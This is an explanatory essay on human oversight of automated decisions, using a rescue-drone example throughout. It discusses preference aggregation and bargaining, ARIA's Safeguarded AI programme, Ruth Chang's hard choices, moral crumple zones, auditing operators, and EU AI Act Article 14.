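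Voting can also fail to produce a winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that simple ways of combining preferences can lead to cycles. Suppose one person ranks the original drone routes P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. For example, if the group votes first between Q and R, and then between the winner and P, it selects P.

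Cycles like this can't happen with an odd number of voters if the policies lie along a line and everyone likes a policy less the farther it is from their favourite. The third person breaks this condition by preferring both extremes to the middle. The condition is often plausible for a front with two objectives, but with three or more there may be no natural line.

A vote also requires a shortlist, and whoever makes it influences the result. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) proposes a way to apply voting rules to all the policies of an MDP rather than only to a shortlist. The method represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the policies together form a geometric shape. A policy then ranks highly for someone if the policies they like more take up only a small part of the shape's volume.

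### When people disagree about the facts

These rules become harder to apply when people dispute the model behind the verified figures. In the earlier wind example, R becomes riskier than Q once the chance of a strong gust passes 10%. A villager who puts that chance at 12% will think Q dominates R, however carefully the software checked its calculation.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that disagreements like this are also a problem for fixed weights. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

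Sharing the cake gives Alice and Bob a utility of 20 each. Suppose instead that the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. With equal weights, it always cuts the cake in half.

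Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general rule for a machine that acts over many steps and may see its surroundings only partially. Let h be everything the machine has observed and done so far. For some starting weights w₁ and w₂, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action a that maximises:

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a]

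P₁(h) is the probability person 1 assigned in advance to the machine's observations, given its actions. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility person 1 would now expect from action a, according to their own beliefs, if the machine follows the same rule afterwards. The terms for person 2 are defined the same way. The software solves the problem backwards from the last step.

If the cake looks red and the starting weights are equal, Alice's utility gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's gets 0.05. Giving Alice the cake scores 13.5, sharing it scores 10 and giving it to Bob scores 1.5.

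Judged from before the machine starts, the policy still maximises a fixed weighted sum of the utility each person expects, given their own beliefs. But as observations arrive, the machine has to give more weight to whoever predicted them better. If the two people share the same beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal, and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

The shift can be large. Suppose a rescue service puts the chance of a strong gust at 2% per flight, a village puts it at 12%, and they start with equal weights:

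| Observations | Rescue service's share | Village's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Ten calm flights | 75% | 25% |
| Ten calm flights, then a gust | 33% | 67% |

Even if the village is right about the wind, there is a 28% chance of ten calm flights in a row. So the village could lose half of its influence through bad luck.

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated grid with two goals. One party wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip. When moves always succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, and the second party's expected reward fell sharply. When moves could slip, the machine's first move slipped, and the first party's weight immediately fell to zero because that party had considered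 a slip impossible.

### Good forecasts and fair claims

The main argument for shifting weights is that both parties would choose them in advance, because each expects to do worse without them. But their agreement is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because they disagree about the odds, and one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

It is also hard to see why people who forecast better should get more protection. A villager who overestimates the wind has as strong a claim not to be hit by a falling drone as one who estimates it correctly. Letting the weights shift seems more reasonable between two companies that can afford to lose a bet than between a rescue service and the people under its flight path.

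In a related objection, a published review of the paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) argued that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another reviewer thought that the rule would discourage cheating, since a party gains weight by supplying an accurate model. Critch is less optimistic, noting that parties could exaggerate their fallbacks to get a better deal, or change their reported beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to them.

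The losing party may also stop cooperating. For example, a village that has lost most of its influence over a drone may ban it. Critch and Russell say their approach could make negotiations more successful if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

The parties can often avoid the problem by sharing evidence first. Critch's result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A month of wind measurements might end the disagreement between the village and the rescue service. If it doesn't, they can set a limit on the risk to residents that holds however the weights change. Each side then gives up some of the benefit it expects from betting, but the limit protects the village if its forecast is wrong.

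### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on combining people's preferences about risk. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use mathematical models and proofs to check the safety of other AI systems. In the programme's first thesis, published in early 2024, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

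ARIA's 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of this plan, including ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risk and bargaining solutions for cases where their differences were irreconcilable. One suggestion was to explore a Pareto front and find a policy that implements the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps.

ARIA also wanted to use societal risk curves to guide deployment decisions. These curves plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use them because people may accept occasional small accidents but not a rare disaster, even if both kill the same number of people on average over time. Such a curve could set limits on a menu of verified policies before anyone starts to bargain.

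In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now focuses more on making society resilient, for example through secure software. It still covers preference aggregation and bargaining, including cases where information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete. These methods may be easier to use in a single energy grid or hospital than in an international agreement, because the affected people are easier to identify.

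ARIA's undated programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists six teams working on the social side. Their subjects include AI that follows the law, public deliberation, and verification that protects private data. A team led by Markus Brill studies how to aggregate safety preferences.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which that project funded, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, leaving the final choice for later. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

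One of their rules lets a group of objectors block an option if none of them approves of it and:

number of objectors / number of approvers > 1 − b

Here b is the share of all options that every objector prefers to the one in question. In the shared drone example, suppose each representative approves any plan they score at 40 or more. Fast has two approvers and one objector, West, which prefers the other two plans. Since 1/2 is greater than 1 − 2/3, West can block Fast. The hikers can block Careful the same way. Only Middle remains, whereas a simple majority threshold would keep all three plans.

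Dong and colleagues compared several rules on existing and simulated data. In one dataset, people judged four AI answers to each of 319 ethical prompts. For 50 of these prompts, a majority threshold accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under a proportional standard. In all nine cases from political surveys, a rule based only on proportional vetoes accepted a candidate whom fewer than half of the voters approved. The rule above avoided both problems in every dataset.

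The paper assumes that people answer honestly. The menu's designer could also manipulate the outcome, because a group's power to block a plan depends on the other options. If the designer added two variants of Fast that were equally bad for West and approved by the same groups, West would prefer only two of the five plans to Fast. Since 1/2 is less than 1 − 2/5, West could no longer block Fast.

Another ARIA-funded paper deals with decisions that need everyone's approval. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a lottery over options that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. In their example, each of three options falls short for at least one of three people:

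| Person | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The lottery selects the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%, and everyone accepts it. The software doesn't need the numbers in the table. It proposes a lottery, and each person accepts or refuses it. Anyone who refuses answers questions about other lotteries until the software can determine exactly which ones they would accept. It then proposes a lottery consistent with all the answers so far. If none exists, it reports that the menu can't satisfy everyone, so the designer knows to look for new options.

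This method doesn't compare people's utilities, and anyone can refuse. But it guarantees each person's minimum only on average, as with the coin toss between P and R. If the lottery selects Option 1, two of the three people get less than their minimum. That may be acceptable for a decision repeated every day, but it is a poor way to make a one-time decision, such as where to build a dam.

### Sharing a river

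The Nile reservoirs that Osika and colleagues describe combine most of these difficulties. The basin covers ten countries, and Ethiopia's construction of a large dam upstream has caused tension with Egypt and Sudan, which fear for their water supply. The paper presents the choice of water releases as an example of a hard decision, not as a record of actual negotiations.

A policy can be on the Pareto front over the objectives without being on the front over the countries. Egypt, for example, wants both water and hydropower. Suppose two policies are equally good for Sudan and Ethiopia, but one gives Egypt more water and the other gives it more power. Both can be on the objectives' front, but if Egypt prefers the one with more water, the other is not on the countries' front, because Egypt would be better off switching and no other country would be worse off. Egypt has to settle this trade-off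 itself before the three countries bargain.

Different rules for choosing would again favor different parties. If each country had one vote, Egypt and Sudan could outvote Ethiopia, but Ethiopia would still control its dam. Nash bargaining would give Ethiopia a better deal because Ethiopia can run the dam alone. To use a weighted sum, the countries would have to agree on whether to base the weights on population, need or something else, and each would have a reason to propose the basis that suits it.

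Suppose Egypt and Ethiopia also disagree about future rainfall, with Egypt expecting wet years and Ethiopia dry ones. If the policy gives more weight to whichever country predicts better, a drought would reduce Egypt's influence just when it was short of water. The countries could instead agree on releases that depend on the river's measured flow, with a minimum supply for each. Software could check whether the policy meets those minimums over a range of possible flows, so the countries would need to agree only on the range.

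A computed front could still make the talks more productive. If Ethiopia argued that releasing more water in dry months would reduce its electricity generation too much, the other two countries could look up the size of the reduction. They would believe the figure only if they trusted the model of the river, so the three countries should build the model together before they discuss how to share the water.

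## Checking whether the choice works as oversight

An operator can pick a good policy without overseeing anything. Someone who always launches the first route on the screen will often launch a reasonable one, because the software has already removed the dominated routes. The choice works as oversight only if it catches errors that would otherwise get through or gives the decision legitimacy it would otherwise lack. A menu of verified policies doesn't guarantee any of the three conditions that, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on: the errors are detectable, the person can identify them, and the available interventions work.

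### The case for a human choice

The argument for letting an operator choose has four steps:

1. The verified figures don't determine which policy is best.
2. The operator can supply what is missing, because they know facts the model lacks, hold authority the designer lacks, or can settle a choice that reasons leave open.
3. The operator actually uses that knowledge, authority or judgement when choosing.
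4. The choice therefore makes the decision better or more legitimate.

Step 1 is true whenever the menu contains a real trade-off. The other steps depend on who the operator is and what they do.

Operators often know things that the model leaves out. Paté-Cornell describes a racing skipper who gets advice from an AI system but may notice a rival's move or a change in the wind that the system didn't predict. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that people who supervise software agents also contribute their own context and expertise, and can adapt when requirements change. This reason for having an operator weakens as the model improves. Once a drone operator reports that foresters cleared the trees in the valley, the designer can update the model, so the next mission doesn't depend on anyone remembering it.

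Authority is a separate reason to leave the choice to people. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access across regions, but it increases transport times and the risk of damage to the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies, plotted the trade-offs between outcomes such as total deaths and regional differences in access, and left the choice to policymakers. Being able to compute the front did not give them the right to decide how many deaths to accept for more equal access. Ammann similarly wants the people affected by choices about acceptable risk to see those choices as legitimate.

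But this argument applies only to an operator who has a mandate. A drone operator who works for the same company as the designer has no more right than the designer to put residents at risk.

### Hard choices

A choice can stay open even when someone has all the facts and the right to decide. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. She rejects the view that such choices are hard only because people lack information. Someone can taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, know exactly how much they like each, and still find neither tastier.

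Her argument works by improving one of the options slightly. Applied to the search drone, it runs as follows:

1. An operator judges that P (10 minutes, 8% risk) is neither better nor worse than R (20 minutes, 1% risk).
2. A new version of P takes 9.5 minutes with the same risk, so it is better than the old P.
3. The operator still doesn't think the new P is better than R.
4. If the old P and R had been equally good, the new P would have to be better than R. So they weren't equally good.

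A weighted sum can't represent this judgement, because P and R tie only if a drone is worth about 143 minutes, and then saving even one second makes P the winner. The judgement can be represented by a range of values for a drone, such as 100 to 200 minutes. P wins at one end of that range and R at the other, even after P gets half a minute faster.

Chang thinks people facing such a choice can either commit or drift. An operator commits by putting their will behind some feature of an option, such as reaching injured people quickly, and this gives them a new reason to choose that option. An operator who just takes the path of least resistance, for example, is drifting.

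Chang's *Human in the Loop!* proposes designing machines to recognise hard choices so that people can give input on them. She argues that tossing a coin is acceptable when options are uncertain or incomparable, but that when they are on a par it is acceptable only for an outside reason, such as saving time. If P and R are on a par, her view would count against tossing a coin between them, which a model checker might recommend. According to *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she also thinks that forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values. She now leads a project at Oxford on building AI systems around this idea, described in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

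Wang agrees that hard choices exist but points out that a Pareto front can't identify them. Two policies can both be on the front when a person clearly prefers one, when the person is indifferent, or when the choice is hard. An operator who received every front would therefore face many easy decisions, with nothing to mark the hard ones. Wang also criticises Chang for not engaging with specific technologies, and thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when little is at stake, such as when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. A minority of philosophers think hard choices are only cases of ignorance. If they are right, the operator should look for more information instead of committing.

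Even if Chang is right, her theory doesn't fully support leaving the choice to an operator. Her main examples concern people choosing their own careers or partners, whereas the drone operator chooses for a hiker and two villages. The operator's commitment to speed gives the residents no obvious reason to accept more risk, so the operator still needs a mandate from them. Chang also considers drifting rational, so her theory gives no grounds for criticizing an operator who approves whatever comes up first. Nobody can tell from a log whether an operator who picked R committed to safety or drifted into the choice.

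### The case against

Critics can argue that the operator's choice comes too late to matter, because the designer has already fixed the options. If every available route crosses a village, the operator cannot protect the residents by choosing a different one.

The reply to this objection is that a restricted choice can still have large effects. Over a thousand missions, choosing R over P saves about 70 drones. An operator can also reject the whole menu and ask for a new one. But rejecting the menu helps only if somebody reads the operator's complaint and has the power and time to change the model. If recomputing the routes takes a day and the hiker has two hours, the operator has to use the menu or abandon it. The objection therefore holds for systems that give the operator no usable way to send a menu back.

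Another argument is that operators can't tell good policies from bad ones. An operator who doesn't understand the figures will either follow the recommendation or pick almost at random, and neither adds any judgement.

However, this weakness depends partly on the display, since explanations helped people reject bad plans in Sukkerd and colleagues' delivery-robot experiment. Selecting and training overseers could also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from people trained to detect failures in AI systems. A mountain rescuer might notice that a route ignores a cable car, while a software specialist might notice that an interval for the wind is suspiciously narrow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers with cases that are known to be wrong.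 It also says that overseers need to know they may override the system, and that their careers shouldn't suffer if doing so slows their work. An audit can test whether these measures are enough in a particular workplace.

### Who takes the blame

A human choice might also protect the designer at the operator's expense. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for cases where people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

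One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that shutting them off made the accident worse, but the press focused on human error and paid much less attention to the design of the control room or to managers who had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

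In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her correctly, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

The same could happen with a verified menu. Suppose the designer underestimates the wind, so that R's real risk is 6% instead of 1%, and a drone crashes into a house. Investigators who look only at the log will find a certificate for the 1% figure, with no errors in the calculation, and the name of the operator who chose R.

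Elish also gives a counterexample in which the operators weren't blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had entered the commands, but the manufacturer and its software got the blame. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. A good investigation can therefore direct blame away from the operator.

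Organisations can prepare for such an investigation by recording who chose the objectives, who supplied each uncertain probability, which policies the designer excluded and what the operator asked to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a useful test called tracing, which checks whether the system's behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could influence it. R's 1% figure traces back to the designer, and the decision to accept a 1% risk traces back to the operator if they understood the risk and could have refused.

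This record won't help if the law assigns responsibility regardless of control. Elish cites a US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though computers now do much of the flying. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

### What the operator adds per mission

Whether an operator improves decisions on average depends partly on how often they correct the system and how often they interfere with it when it was right. Suppose the software recommends a policy, and in 20% of missions a hidden fact makes switching to another policy worth 10 units. An operator spots the fact 70% of the time. In 10% of the other missions they switch wrongly, at a cost of 4 units. Their average contribution per mission is:

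0.2 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.40 − 0.32 = 1.08

| Operator | Spots the hidden fact | Switches wrongly | Gain | Loss | Net value per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| Usually spots it | 70% | 10% | 1.40 | 0.32 | +1.08 |
| Always accepts the recommendation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Often misses it | 30% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

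An operator who often misses the hidden fact does worse than one who always accepts the recommendation. With these numbers, an operator adds value only if their rate of correct switches is more than 1.6 times their rate of wrong ones. For the operator in the last row, the ratio is 1.2.

Sukkerd and colleagues' results show how much the display could matter. Without explanations, their participants rejected 44% of bad plans and 32% of good ones. Operators who switched policies at those rates would lose 0.14 units per mission. With explanations, participants rejected 75% of bad plans and 11% of good ones, and operators who switched at those rates would gain 1.15 units. This assumes that an operator who rejects a bad plan also finds the better one, which participants didn't have to do.

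The value also depends on how good the model is. If the designer improves it until hidden facts matter in only 5% of missions, the operator who spots 70% of those cases and switches wrongly in 10% of other missions loses an average of 0.03 units per mission. An operator who was useful with the old model should therefore override the new one less often. But an operator can still be useful when hidden facts rarely matter, if the stakes are high enough. If a hidden fact matters in 1% of missions but switching in those missions is worth 200 units, the same operator adds about 1 unit per mission.

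This calculation leaves out the operator's wages, any delay while they decide, and what the designer learns when an operator explains a switch, which could improve every later mission. An average can also hide a single disastrous intervention. To score the missions, somebody has to express drones, minutes and injuries in the same units, which settles the trade-off that the operator was supposed to judge. If two policies are on a par, neither choice counts as a mistake, so the calculation has nothing to measure.

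It also leaves out legitimacy. Residents might accept a loss of 0.2 units per mission to have a person who answers to them and can refuse to fly. They might also object to an operator who adds 1.08 units if nobody asked them who should hold that power.

### An audit

An organisation can estimate these rates, and test for other weaknesses, by giving operators cases designed for the purpose. It should run these cases in simulation, or make sure that the software stops a bad policy before launch.

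| Test | What a poor result suggests | What a good result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in a dominated option | The operator isn't comparing the figures, or values something that they leave out | That the operator can weigh real trade-offs |
| Reorder or rescale the display | The presentation is influencing the choice | That the choice is a good one |
| Repeat a choice later | The operator is careless, has changed their mind or finds the choice hard | That the operator has thought it through, since habit is also consistent |
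| Ask for the trade-off rate | The operator has misread the figures or cares about something else | That the people affected would accept the rate |
| Count how often the whole menu is sent back | If it never happens, the operator may be unable or unwilling to object | That objections lead to better menus |

For the dominated option, the software could add a 16-minute route with a 6% risk, which is worse than Q on both objectives. Avoiding it a few times proves little, because an operator who picks at random from four routes has about a 6% chance of avoiding it in all ten of ten menus, and one who always picks the fastest route will never choose it. Presenting the bad route as the software's recommendation makes the test harder, because an operator who approves recommendations automatically will fail. If an operator does pick it, the auditor should ask why before counting it as an error,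 since the operator may know that the route avoids a school.

When an operator faces the same choice repeatedly and sometimes picks P and sometimes R, Chang's small improvement can help explain why. If making P half a minute faster leads them to pick it consistently, they were probably close to indifferent. If they keep alternating, they may be facing a hard choice or not paying attention. Their record with dominated options helps distinguish these two explanations, because an inattentive operator will probably pick some dominated options as well.

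An operator's stated trade-off rate may conflict with the policies they choose, since people often weigh objectives differently when choosing than when naming a figure. The auditor should ask the operator about any mismatch, because they may have misunderstood the question or be worried about residents.

A count of rejected menus is hard to interpret without knowing how many deserved rejection. If an operator has sent back none of 200 menus, all 200 could have been good. To test whether the operator would reject a bad menu, the auditor can include 20 with an error the operator should notice, such as a mission time that would require the drone to exceed its top speed. The auditor should also check what happened to the menus that operators sent back. If the designer returned them all unchanged, the operators could object but their objections had no effect.

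To estimate the value per mission, the auditor can plant hidden facts in some simulated missions and leave others unchanged. Small samples give only rough estimates. If an operator spots 14 of 20 hidden facts, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%.

Even a thorough audit can test only for problems the auditor has thought of. If neither the designer nor the auditor has realised that drone noise drives sheep off a cliff, no planted menu will contain that mistake. Residents and farmers should therefore be able to suggest cases.

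### Picking, vetoing, revising or setting a rule

Picking one policy from a menu isn't the only way for a person to exercise control:

| Role | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one policy | Decisions are occasional, the menu is short and the operator has local knowledge | A better policy may not be on the menu |
| Vetoing | Bad policies are easier to recognise than the best one, and there is a safe alternative | The system's proposal goes ahead unless somebody objects |
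| Revising the objectives | There is time to recompute, and the situation may differ from the model | It takes more time and skill |
| Setting a rule in advance | Decisions are frequent or very fast, and the affected people can help to write the rule | The rule can't use facts that emerge later |

A veto requires less of the operator than choosing from the whole front, but its value depends on what happens after the operator uses it. If the alternative to a risky flight is a 90-minute search on foot, stopping the drone may be more dangerous for the hiker. Paté-Cornell argues that military commanders must be able to stop automatic combat systems, but acknowledges that this ability could make the systems vulnerable and ineffective.

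Some decisions happen too fast for a person to make or veto. A self-driving car repeatedly selects a path by minimising a weighted sum of objectives such as safety, comfort and progress. Wang notes that engineers set these weights using test scenarios, and that nobody claims the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. People can influence such decisions only in advance, by examining the weights or setting limits on them. The liver policies are similar, because each ranks patients automatically once officials adopt it.

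Setting a rule can also transfer blame. Paté-Cornell imagines a self-driving car with a knob that lets the passenger choose how much risk to accept. She notes that a crash at a high setting could raise questions of liability. The passenger could then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely understood. Rethink Priorities warns that a reckless AI agent can also expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability.

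These roles work well together because each decision can fall to people with the time and authority to make it. For the search drone, the villages could agree in advance on a maximum risk to residents, the rescue service could revise the objectives each season, and the operator could pick a route within the risk limit and stop the flight if conditions changed.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that provides the system has to enable the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

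- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

This list doesn't include picking from a menu. An operator who can choose P, Q or R but can't refuse to fly would lack one of the required powers, however carefully they compared the routes. Article 14 also doesn't require evidence that the overseer improves decisions, so an organisation could comply with an operator who makes results worse by 0.2 units per mission.

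Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the law requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation has a separate duty, under Article 26, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. They also point out that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the correct decision would have been. Planted dominated options could help because their correct answer is known, at least on the stated objectives, but they don't show which answer is correct in a real choice between P and R.

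These requirements don't apply yet. The original Act was due to apply in full by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 now applies from:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains
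- **2 August 2028** for AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the laws listed in Annex I

Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. But if public authorities are meant to use them, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

The provider's description of a system can affect whether it counts as a safety component. According to the regulation's preamble, software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and software intended solely for performance optimisation doesn't qualify. A company could describe a route planner either way, although it would be difficult to describe it as solely performance optimisation if its menu listed the probability of a crash.

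Article 14 applies less directly to the search drone. Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes civil aviation rules for AI safety components. The drone operator's powers will therefore depend on how those rules adapt Article 14.
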